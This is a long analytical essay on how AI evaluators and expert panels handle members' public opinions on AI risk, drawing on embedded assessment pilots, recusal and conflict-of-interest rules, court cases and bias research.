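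Under UC Merced's *Committee on Research (COR)*, the policy of a university committee in California, a member steps aside if she has already given, in another capacity, an opinion or formal recommendation on the issue under consideration. The policy adds that honest intellectual disagreement is not a reason for recusal. An AI evaluator could adopt this rule for particular models and companies, but if it defined "the issue" as AI risk in general, it would have to recuse most of its specialists.

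### Working inside the companies

Embedded evaluators also have to accept terms from the company they are checking. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams have. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the company cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

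OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot that followed in November much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Its protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

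The details differ between assessors. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under further terms from Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

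Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI tests its own models for deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The public report could therefore be reassuring even if the committee received alarming findings about an internal model. Transluce can say so publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

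These published terms restrict what information an evaluator can disclose, but none forbids her to express a policy position or criticise the company in general terms. In practice, limits on disclosure are hard to separate from limits on opinion, because an evaluator who has seen something alarming inside a company may be free to call the company reckless but not to explain why. Readers would then have to decide how much to trust her, which is the problem independent evaluation is supposed to solve.

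Companies can also influence who speaks. OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's embedded team, and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds don't include opinions. But OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and the larger assessment Transluce hopes to do in 2027 still depends on an agreement. An evaluator who wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to be polite, even without a clause about speech.

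Mowshowitz thought people should welcome the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but he recognised that it did not fulfil Altman's promise. He was more doubtful about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and whose role looked to him a lot like contract work. An evaluator whose main job is to help a company improve its product is hard to call independent. Under the accountants' rules, a self-review threat could arise if Goodfire later assessed a model it had helped to fix.

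### Speaking in a personal capacity

Evaluators who comment on policy often add a disclaimer that they are not speaking for their employer. Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) is a good test of how much such a disclaimer achieves. Cotra, who is on METR's technical staff, published the essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence in September and opened it by saying that all the views were her own.

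Cotra's essay takes several policy positions. She wrote that AI companies should keep slowing down on their own "as needed" to manage their safety practices and that they had room to do more, but she did not call for a halt. She also thought the industry would probably need shared technical standards, enforced uniformly and across borders, to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

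In the same essay, Cotra also spoke as a member of METR. She discussed "our Hugging Face report" and hoped that outside scientists would not have to trust that "we are making the right judgment calls". Readers would struggle to tell when she was speaking as an employee and when as a private citizen. Her knowledge of METR's work is part of what makes the essay worth reading, so removing every "we" would have made it tidier but less informative.

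Cotra also wrote that no company was making public safety claims that together adequately covered the important questions about losing control. METR's confidentiality policy discourages blanket statements outside official communication, and this looks a little like one. But the policy was meant to prevent leaks, and anyone can check Cotra's claim against what the companies have published. Even with the disclaimer, her claim is an unfavourable judgement on every developer that METR might assess.

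A disclaimer makes clear that the institution has not endorsed an opinion, which is useful to METR and fair to colleagues who disagree. It can't show that the author will set the opinion aside when she evaluates a model. An observer's test for bias concerns what this evaluator thinks about this case, and she holds the same opinion whether or not she is at work. Readers would have learned more about any possible prejudgment from a note listing the companies she was assessing at the time.

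Cotra's main argument offers better protection against bias than her disclaimer. She wants third-party investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and recognise a poor or overly friendly evaluator. The same evidence would help them recognise a hostile one. She admitted that METR had not fully done this in its Hugging Face investigation, since it described its methods but did not share its prompts or code. She also called the science of the subject nascent, which suggests an open mind. However, publishing evidence cannot reveal the tests that an evaluator never thought to run, and companies will sometimes redact the evidence that matters most.

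### The signatory and the sceptic at a private evaluator

Suppose the two evaluators now work for a private organisation that is about to test the developer's new model. Neither has created an advocacy threat under the accountants' code, because the signatory has not promoted a client and the sceptic did not make his statement on this developer's behalf, though it may please every developer. He would count as the developer's advocate if he had testified against a safety bill at its request. The code has no equivalent rule for the signatory if she testified for the same bill on behalf of a campaign group, although doing so might influence her judgement just as much.

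Apollo's recusal rule would let both the signatory and the sceptic take part, because neither has a financial interest. The sceptic might have more difficulty with its communication norms, since he would need evidence for calling the fears unfounded. The result of METR's test would depend on whom the evaluator treats as the reasonable person. A developer's shareholder might trust the assessment less after learning about the signatory's letter, while a member of the public might trust it less after reading the sceptic's remarks. The evaluator could avoid favouring either one by disclosing both statements and having a colleague with a different outlook check the choice of tests.

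If the evaluators worked inside the company on terms like Transluce's, the developer would also have to approve the team. It might call the signatory's letter a conflict of interest, although the letter gives her no stake in the outcome. It would have no reason to object to the sceptic, and the campaign group would have no chance to refuse him. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declines. Also reporting which staff are refused, and why, would help outsiders see whether a developer was choosing its evaluators by their opinions.

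## How do expert panels treat members with known views?

A private evaluator can ask a colleague with a different outlook to check one person's choice of tests. The organisers of an expert panel can do more because they choose the whole group. They can exclude people with strong views, or include them and appoint others who disagree. Most written rules for panels combine these approaches, and they are usually stricter about financial interests than about opinions.

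### Admitting strong views and balancing them

The main American rule is the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* of 1972, which covers committees that advise federal agencies and the president, including the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and suited to its functions. Congress evidently expected members to hold views, because it required those views to be balanced. The act also requires safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members.

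In practice the requirement is loose. The National Academies have pointed out that it clearly binds committees that Congress creates, but binds those set up by the executive branch only "to the extent" applicable, which the act does not define. Agencies must write a plan for balancing any committee they set up by choice, according to GSA's *Membership Balance Plan Guidance* (2011). A 2004 review by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the official guidance at the time did not address what information would help agencies judge balance, so an agency could call a committee balanced without asking its members what they had said in public.

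Walters, in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, explained that judges had mostly refused to review whether committees were balanced, or had deferred heavily to the agency, because they could find no usable standard in the act's wording. In one case, consumer groups objected that a federal committee on bacteria in food had no consumer representatives. A district court dismissed the claim because the groups had not shown that anyone's viewpoint was missing, and the appeals court let the dismissal stand, as Judge Edwards recounted in his partial dissent in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*. Scientists from food companies may well care about consumers, and consumers have no obvious way to prove that a particular scientist doesn't.

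The US National Academies, private institutions that advise the government on science, have a more detailed rule. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) allows someone with strong views to join a committee if he or she "remains open to new learning that could change his/her views". The Academies may then need to add members who disagree with that person. They will not appoint anyone whose views no new learning or discussion could change. This rule resembles the closed-mind standard, but the Academies apply it before the work begins, when they can still question the candidate and choose someone else.

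A financial conflict normally rules a candidate out, even if she is open-minded. The Academies make an exception only if they can't find someone else available who has the expertise and no conflict. They don't count assets worth less than $15,000.

They also disclose members' opinions, both when they form a committee and in its report. The rule covers any public statement from the past five years in which a member "takes a position on an issue that is central" to the committee's work. The member must have "authored" the statement, alone or with others, so the rule would cover an open letter she helped to write but perhaps not one she only signed. A separate rule covers past work for organisations that have taken public positions on the issue.

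The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, makes much the same distinction. According to an IPCC background paper, outside reviewers had pointed to the American policy as a possible model. The current policy, IPCC (2024), applies the term "conflict of interest" only when someone could gain directly and materially from a report. "Holding a view that one believes to be correct" is not a conflict if the person does not gain from it. Bias, which the policy defines as a strongly held point of view, "can and should be managed through the selection of a balance of perspectives".

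The IPCC discloses much less than the Academies. Its form covers testimony for companies and other organisations, and seats on the boards of advocacy groups, but it has no specific question about articles or open letters. The completed forms are confidential, so readers have to trust that the organisers balanced the author teams. Readers of an Academies report can check the members' statements for themselves.

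Even with disclosure, people argue about whether organisers follow their own rules. The CSPI, an American consumer group, studied Academies panels and reported serious breaches of the rules on both balance and conflicts of interest. It counted any financial tie to a relevant company in the previous five years as a direct conflict. The Academies replied that this definition would make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified experts. The dispute was therefore partly about what counts as a conflict, but the complaint about balance would remain even under the Academies' own definition.

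### Treating an opinion as an interest

NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, treats what the IPCC calls bias as a possible conflict of interest. Under its policy (NICE, 2025), a person has a non-financial interest if she "has published a clear opinion about the matter under consideration" or belongs to a lobbying group with an interest in health.

The consequences depend on the person's role. At NICE, nobody with a direct interest in a guideline's subject may chair a committee working only on that guideline. In one of NICE's examples, a professor who has publicly supported a particular programme for reducing drinking among schoolchildren could not chair a committee deciding whether to recommend it. NICE is strict about chairs because they have more influence over the discussion and help decide how to handle other members' conflicts. It also chooses them mainly for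 their skill in running a group and gets specialist knowledge from the other members.

NICE excludes opinionated chairs, but an ordinary member with a published opinion may only have to declare it. If that seems insufficient, the committee can use partial exclusion, which lets her answer questions but not help write the recommendations. Complete exclusion is also possible, but NICE expects a milder measure to be enough in many cases, especially if other members' views balance hers. On contentious subjects, it accepts that it may need people with strong views and asks for "a balance of views".

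The committee's public register of interests normally goes back only 12 months before appointment, so an expert who signed a letter three years ago might not have to list it. NICE partly compensates by asking appointment panels to consider earlier statements that might affect a candidate's objectivity, and by having staff check published sources. The Academies' five-year rule would still be better for AI, where a person's best-known statement is often a few years old.

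### Sanjay Kaul and the prasugrel panel

In February 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its committee on heart drugs whether to approve prasugrel, a blood thinner that Eli Lilly had developed with Daiichi Sankyo. The drug reduced heart attacks but increased internal bleeding. Sanjay Kaul, a cardiologist who specialised in evaluating clinical trials, was about to attend his first meeting as a voting member. *FDA Admits Error In Barring Doctor From Panel* (Perrone, 2009) reports that he had criticised Lilly's evidence at a conference the previous November and predicted that prasugrel would at best be a "niche" product.

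Days before the meeting, Lilly told the FDA that Kaul might have an "intellectual bias". The trade magazine MM+M reported that, on the Friday before the meeting, FDA staff became concerned about five conference abstracts. Junior officials decided there was no time to assess the matter properly and told Kaul not to come. The committee then voted nine to zero for approval.

Later that month the FDA admitted its mistake. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug division, said staff should have consulted higher-level officials about the decision. Perrone reported that the agency had since found no unreasonable bias. John Jenkins, who oversaw new drugs, reviewed the abstracts and concluded that Kaul "was critically analyzing the data". He saw nothing that would let anyone predict Kaul's vote.

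The FDA's criteria for intellectual bias were little help to its staff. Rawson's *The Prasugrel Backlash* described them as seven vague paragraphs from the early 1990s. Officials found other cases easier. Sidney Wolfe, of the campaign group Public Citizen, had to sit out a meeting on a family of painkillers because he had petitioned the FDA to take them off the market. Steve Nissen, a cardiologist who had publicly supported prasugrel's approval, said he had recused himself from the meeting that Kaul missed.

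Wolfe had already asked the agency to make the decision the committee was to advise on. Kaul had published an analysis of the trial, and such analysis is part of what a panel needs from an expert. The distinction is imperfect because "niche" was also partly a verdict on the product, but someone can expect a drug to have limited use and still vote to approve it. For a later review of contraceptives, the FDA offered to let Wolfe join the discussion but not vote (Pink Sheet, *Prasugrel Advisory Committee Highlights FDA's Continued Credibility Gap*). This was close to NICE's partial exclusion and might also have been a reasonable answer to Lilly's complaint.

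Woodcock pointed out that one vote could not have changed the result, but Kaul might have persuaded other members. The D.C. Circuit had made a similar point about Dixon's influence in *Cinderella*. Public Citizen objected to losing a member with "substantial knowledge". Rawson thought a vote of nine to one would probably have served Lilly better than a unanimous one followed by a congressional investigation.

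If officials drop a challenged member of an AI panel when they are short of time, a company can wait until the last week before a meeting to object. An agency could set a deadline for objections. If it has not ruled on an objection by the meeting, it could let the member take part and record the objection in the minutes.

### The replacement of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Insurers generally have to cover the vaccines it recommends. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members on 9 June 2025, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026).

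Kennedy argued that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest, that it had become a "rubber stamp" for vaccines, and that only removing every member would restore public confidence. His department added that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of members until 2028. The conflict-of-interest charge concerns money and the "rubber stamp" charge concerns prejudgment, but the department's reason concerns which administration chooses the members.

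Kennedy, who had long campaigned against vaccines, promised not to appoint "ideological anti-vaxxers", but several of his first choices had well-known positions on vaccines. Robert Malone, who had done early research on mRNA, had become a prominent critic of mRNA Covid-19 vaccines. Retsef Levi, a management professor, had called for an end to their use. Vicky Pebsworth had worked with a group that campaigns against vaccine mandates. Cody Meissner, a paediatrician who had served on the committee before, held more conventional views.

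The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, arguing in part that the new committee was not fairly balanced. They had a better chance than the consumer groups in the food case because the federal appeals court in Boston had held in 2020 that judges could review a committee's balance. That case concerned a 2017 Environmental Protection Agency rule on panel membership. The government replied that the new members all had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

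On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that the medical groups were likely to win their claim about the committee's balance. He first identified a gap in expertise, as he thought at most six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. Groom Law Group's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* quotes his criticism that the government had replaced the members without the usual "rigorous screening". He blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside votes the committee had taken under Kennedy, including one that weakened its advice on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. He also blocked a cut in the number of routine childhood vaccines.

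The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed that remedy (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. A government lawyer said the ruling was keeping it from meeting because a court might also block any new appointees. A lawyer for the medical groups argued that the block was protecting public health.

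According to the *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), Murphy also asked whether the balance rule applied at all, since a 2025 U.S. Supreme Court ruling about a different health panel might have taken ACIP outside the advisory committee act. The medical groups said the ruling had not done so, because ACIP's recommendations take effect only when the CDC's director adopts them.

Kennedy's complaints, even if accurate, did not justify replacing the whole committee at once. He could have removed any members who had financial conflicts and, if the committee had too few critics of vaccines, added some as other members' terms ended. Replacing everyone removed the people who would have balanced his appointees. The judge's emphasis on expertise was prudent because it spared him from deciding which opinions about vaccines were reasonable. But a test of expertise can favour the established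 view if people rarely gain experience in a field without accepting that view.

### Three AI panels

The EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under the Act and Implementing Regulation 2025/454, the European Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must have current expertise, be independent of every AI provider and be able to work "diligently, accurately and objectively". Each must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office has to manage conflicts. The Act does not define "interests" or mention published opinions, so it is unclear whether experts must declare open letters they have signed.

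Besides summarising research, this panel advises on which models pose systemic risk, and it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a particular model presents a concrete risk in the EU. The Commission may investigate in response. An alert is therefore much like an official position on a specific case, and an expert who has already called that model dangerous in an interview should take no part in it.

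The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The selection rules require a mix of disciplines, regions and sexes, and allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. UN employees cannot serve. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the first 40 over American objections.

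The panel is to publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it assesses evidence without recommending policies. Its rules do much more to balance members' countries than their opinions. Forty experts from forty countries could meet the geographical requirement even if they all had the same view of AI's dangers.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Governments asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, to chair it. About 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide the content. The report makes no policy recommendations. It lists contributors' names and affiliations, which readers can use to start looking up their views.

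Bengio has taken public positions on AI policy, and he chairs the main international survey of the evidence those positions rest on. In 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI.

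Bengio could not chair the report if it were a NICE guideline on whether to pause AI development. The National Academies would probably let him chair it, as long as he was open to changing his mind, they disclosed his statements, and other members disagreed with him. The IPCC's policy would not treat his opinions as a conflict of interest, though he might have to disclose his position at LawZero.

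The chair's role is easier to defend because the report makes no recommendations, so he does not have to decide the question on which he campaigns. But a chair still influences which studies get attention and how strongly the summary describes a risk. The contributors provide some balance. Senior advisers to the interim edition included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks such fears are overstated. The report would still be more convincing to sceptics if it printed contributors' public positions next to their affiliations, or had a co-chair with a different outlook.

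### Which views need a place?

Organisers can balance a panel only if they have some idea of the range of reasonable opinion. NICE can accept a chair who believes smoking is harmful, because almost every expert agrees. Experts on AI agree on much less. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report described some who thought humans were likely to lose control of AI within several years, others who considered this implausible, and others who thought the risk was modest but deserved attention because the harm would be so great. Someone who considers loss of control implausible might think a panel with equal numbers from each group was badly skewed towards alarm.

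One solution is to copy the distribution of opinion in the field, but the result depends on who counts as part of the field. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* criticised an Academies committee on whether research still needs monkeys and other primates. Ten of its 13 members had used animals in research. Only three had expertise in the alternatives, and two of those also used animals. Such a committee might represent primate researchers quite accurately, but it was reviewing their own practice. In AI, many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and many others joined safety organisations because they were already worried, so a panel that mirrored either group would import its views.

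Another solution is to give places to the people the decision affects, as the consumer groups wanted in the food case. This is fair to them, but the organisers would still have to decide how many places each group should get, and nearly everyone has some stake in AI. Affected people may also lack the expertise to weigh a technical result. They could instead submit evidence that the panel has to answer in writing.

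A more practical approach is to start from the panel's task, as the American act does when it refers to a committee's functions. Suppose a panel has to decide whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen. It needs biologists who disagree about how much of that work depends on hands-on skill, and testers who disagree about how well a written exam predicts laboratory success, but it does not need equal numbers of people for and against a halt to frontier training. The organisers could ask each candidate what answer she expects and what evidence would change her mind, then publish a summary of the replies. A candidate on either side who could not name any such evidence would fail the Academies' test.

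Organisers can still hear from people whose views fall outside the range they accept, either by calling them as witnesses or by giving them a seat without a vote, as the FDA offered Wolfe. This has little downside and helps if the organisers have drawn the range too narrowly. Equal voting power would be harder to justify because it can make a fairly settled question look open, as it could if half of a vaccine committee doubted that measles is dangerous.

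Whoever chooses a panel's members can also have prejudged the question. Kennedy could describe his committee as a correction to a one-sided one, and a future minister could say the same after filling an AI panel with campaigners or investors. Independent selection, published reasons and staggered terms would make it harder to fill a panel with one side. At the UN, the secretary-general and the General Assembly share the choice of members, whereas the European Commission appoints the EU experts who advise it.

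Balancing a panel also does not make closed-minded members more open. Two such members with opposing views may cancel each other's votes and leave the decision to someone whose views fall between theirs. Balancing works best when each member has to explain her reasons to people who know the subject and can change the result.

### The signatory and the sceptic on a panel

Suppose the agency appoints a panel of nine to recommend its danger threshold, and both evaluators apply. The National Academies could appoint both if each was open to new evidence. Their disclosure rule would cover the sceptic's statement that the fears are unfounded. It might not cover the signatory's letter if she did not help write it, and readers would then learn of the sceptic's view but not hers. An AI panel that copied the rule should also require members to disclose letters they have signed.

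Under the NICE policy, the answer depends on what counts as "the matter under consideration". The sceptic's opinion bears more directly on where to set a threshold, but the signatory's would be more relevant if the panel had to advise on whether to halt training. In either case, NICE would look for a chair with no published opinion on the question and could let both join as members, perhaps excluding them from the final recommendation.

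The agency's original plan to assign both evaluators to the same model is already a balanced panel of two. Each would have a colleague who notices different omissions, but this helps only if they have equal authority. If the sceptic led the test, he could end it before the signatory thought they had tested enough. The agency could put someone else in charge, let either evaluator request further tests within a fixed budget, and include any remaining disagreement in the report. If the developer complained about the signatory on the Friday before testing began, the agency should have someone assess the complaint before deciding whether to remove her.

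## Does public advocacy distort judgement or cost trust?

A panel's organisers can include both signatories and sceptics, and an agency can ask both to avoid public comment during a test. The need for these measures depends partly on whether people who have taken a public position judge evidence worse afterwards, and whether the public trusts them less. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly with people other than AI evaluators. The answers may differ, since an evaluator could judge fairly and still lose the public's trust, or keep it while slanting her results.

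### Defending a view already given

In *Cinderella*, the D.C. Circuit assumed that an official who has spoken in public will find it hard to change course. Psychologists have tested a similar idea. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous, while others had to sign them and expected to justify them to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and the rest did so afterwards.

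Coders scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for how far the writer recognised competing considerations and connected them. A participant who wrote only that execution is barbaric would score 1. One who wrote that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing an innocent person would score 3.

The order made almost no difference to anonymous participants, who averaged 1.56 if they wrote before giving an opinion and 1.64 if they wrote afterwards. Participants who expected to justify themselves to a stranger of unknown politics averaged 2.05 if they wrote before giving an opinion, but only 1.39 if they wrote afterwards. Expecting to justify themselves made people think harder if they had not yet taken a position and less hard if they had. Tetlock and colleagues called the second reaction "defensive bolstering", because people spent their effort on finding reasons why they were right.

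This is the best evidence for treating a public signature differently from a private belief. Having to defend a stated opinion narrowed participants' thinking, while stating one anonymously did not. But the experiment's conditions differ from those of AI evaluation. The participants had no professional duty to be accurate, and they had committed themselves only minutes earlier. They also received no new evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the committed participants would have ignored it. Complex thinking also isn't necessarily accurate, and an evaluator can be right to say in one sentence that a model plainly can't do a task.

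Another result is more favourable to advocates. Participants who knew the listener's politics and had not yet given an opinion moved towards the listener's side. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal, they averaged about 5.5 for a liberal listener and 4.4 for a conservative one, compared with 4.8 for the anonymous group. Participants who had given their opinions before writing did not shift significantly. An evaluator who has taken a public position may therefore be stubborn, but she may also be harder for a superior to sway.

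Pressure from superiors can reduce accuracy. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance, and half of them learned that a supervisor had already rated it badly. Those who knew this and also had to answer for their ratings were harsher than the others, and less accurate on one standard measure. A junior researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute who has never spoken publicly about AI still knows what her directors wrote to the prime minister. A rule that barred only junior staff from public advocacy would leave this source of bias in place.

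### Working for a side

Forensic experts advise courts on matters such as how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score each offender on two widely used risk scales (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). They led some of the experts to believe that the defence had hired them and others that the prosecution had.

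Forensic experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The widest gap was about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. The effect was stronger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgement. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* noted that some experts showed no bias. Murrie said the experts were "less objective than they thought".

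In real trials, lawyers can choose experts who already agree with them, so a gap between the two sides' experts may reflect their earlier opinions. Murrie and colleagues ruled this out by assigning each expert to a side. The bias they found came from affiliation, without any public statement or prior belief about the case, so their experiment is more relevant to an evaluator whom a developer pays or hosts than to someone who signed a letter. It also suggests that professional training and a standard scoring sheet are not enough to prevent bias. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarised later work suggesting that the bias is worse when the evidence is poor, as it often is in a young science like AI evaluation.

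Research on psychotherapy comes closer to the case of an expert with a known opinion. People who compare two therapies have often invented one of them, trained in it or praised it in print. Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 earlier meta-analyses in 2013 and found a moderate correlation, about 0.26, between a researcher's allegiance to a therapy and how well that therapy did. This doesn't prove bias, because researchers may favour a therapy after seeing it work, or may deliver it with more skill. Reviewers also often infer allegiance from what a researcher has published or developed, which mixes private belief with public commitment and career interest. Munder and colleagues also found that the correlation varied with whether the reviewers believed in allegiance bias.

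None of this research directly tests whether public advocacy distorts evaluators' judgement. A direct test would have evaluators who share a belief, only some of whom have published it, assess the same model. The research does give fair grounds for thinking that having to defend a stated view narrows people's thinking, and good grounds for thinking that working for one side shifts their scores. We can still only guess how much having signed a public statement in the past changes an evaluator's results.

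### Where a prior view can enter a test

Suppose the agency asks the signatory and the sceptic to find out whether a new model helps novices make a pathogen. Their opinions could affect the result at five points.

The first step is to choose which threat to test for, and here the agency has already done that. If the choice had been theirs, the signatory might have tested for pathogens and loss of control, and the sceptic for fraud and faulty medical advice. Bias in this choice is hard to detect because the report contains no wrong figures for a threat that nobody tested.

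They must then decide how many times to test the model. Suppose it has the same 2% chance of completing a dangerous step on every attempt. The probability of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred. The sceptic expects failure, so ten failures may satisfy him. The signatory may keep going until an attempt succeeds and then stop, and the sceptic will want to see the success repeated. Each is acting reasonably from their own point of view, but evaluators who stop when they get the result they expected will get that result too often.

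Policy views can also affect the result through the choice of the agency's danger threshold. Suppose that in a trial, 15 of 50 novices succeed using the model and 9 of 50 succeed using only the internet, so the model seems to raise the success rate from 18% to 30%. That 12-point rise crosses a threshold of 10 percentage points but not one of 15. The right threshold depends on how much risk the public should bear, which can't be derived from biology. Policy views belong in that choice, but someone who makes it after seeing the scores is also deciding whether the model crosses the threshold.

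The result is also ambiguous because the groups are so small. The usual 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about −5 points to +29, so the sceptic can fairly say that chance might explain the whole difference, and the signatory can point to the upper end.

Finally, the person writing the summary can accurately describe the same result as "We found no statistically significant increase in novices' success" or as "We could not rule out that the model more than doubles novices' success." A minister who reads only the first sentence will get quite a different idea of the model from one who reads only the second.

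Some disagreement would remain even if neither evaluator were biased. Suppose a result is four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. If the signatory thought beforehand that the chance of danger was 50%, she should now put it at 80%. If the sceptic started at 5%, he should now be at about 17%. Both have updated correctly by Bayes' theorem, and neither has a closed mind. Their judgement is distorted only if they treat the result as stronger or weaker evidence than it is, perhaps because of something they once said in public. A good report would therefore state how strongly the result points towards danger, and give the evaluators' overall estimates separately. Readers who started with a different estimate could then update their own.

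### Which safeguards help?

Making evaluators more accountable may not improve their judgement. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not. Accountability helps only under demanding conditions, when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A National Academies chapter reviewed studies with similarly mixed results. Accountability sometimes made people attend more to evidence against their view, and sometimes made them more defensive and more committed to a failing course.

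An agency can come close to the helpful kind by fixing its criteria in advance. Before testing the model, the evaluators write down how many attempts they will make, what counts as success, where the threshold is and how they will analyse the scores. This prevents them from moving the threshold later or stopping when the results suit them, and it lets readers see any departure from the plan. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023), a study of trust described below, contains a small example of such a departure. Zhang planned to collect 4,000 responses, but the survey company had collected 4,260 by the time he downloaded them. He disclosed this and showed that the first 4,000 gave almost the same results.

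However, a plan can still reflect the opinions of the person who writes it. If the sceptic drafts it, ten attempts may become the official number. A rigid plan would also work poorly if the model did something nobody had foreseen. The agency should let evaluators add tests as they go, as long as the report labels them as additions.

Publishing the data lets outsiders check the interpretation and the wording. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, could re-examine Zhang's work because he had made his data public. They contributed to the Institute for Replication, which organises such checks on a large scale. Its teams work from the original data and code and submit a standard report (Brodeur, 2026). The institute stresses to them that the aim is not to show that a result fails, which is sensible because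 people checking someone else's work can prejudge it too. In AI, some data would be dangerous to publish, such as prompts that drew out instructions for a weapon, but a second team with security clearance could check those in private.

Pairing evaluators who disagree is a better remedy for tests that nobody thought to run, but the research suggests that the agency should set this up carefully. The experts in Murrie's study shifted their scores merely because they thought they were on a side, so telling the pair to act as prosecution and defence could worsen both evaluators' judgement. Tetlock's participants thought hardest when they did not know their listener's views, but these evaluators would know each other's. The agency might do better to have the two write one plan together and then send it to a reviewer whose name they learn only afterwards. The evaluators could also give the novices'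 work to graders who don't know which novices had access to the model. This would take little effort and keep the graders' expectations about the model from affecting the scores.

Separating testers from decision-makers helps at the decision stage. An official who did not run the trial has no method to defend, and she can apply a threshold that the testers did not help set. But she still depends on what they chose to measure and how long they kept trying, and she may have taken public positions of her own. Separation therefore works better as an addition to the other safeguards than as a replacement for them.

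### How the public reacts to scientists who advocate

The best-known experiment on trust found little harm from advocacy. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University showed over 1,200 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, as one of the team described in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The post varied between participants, with six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

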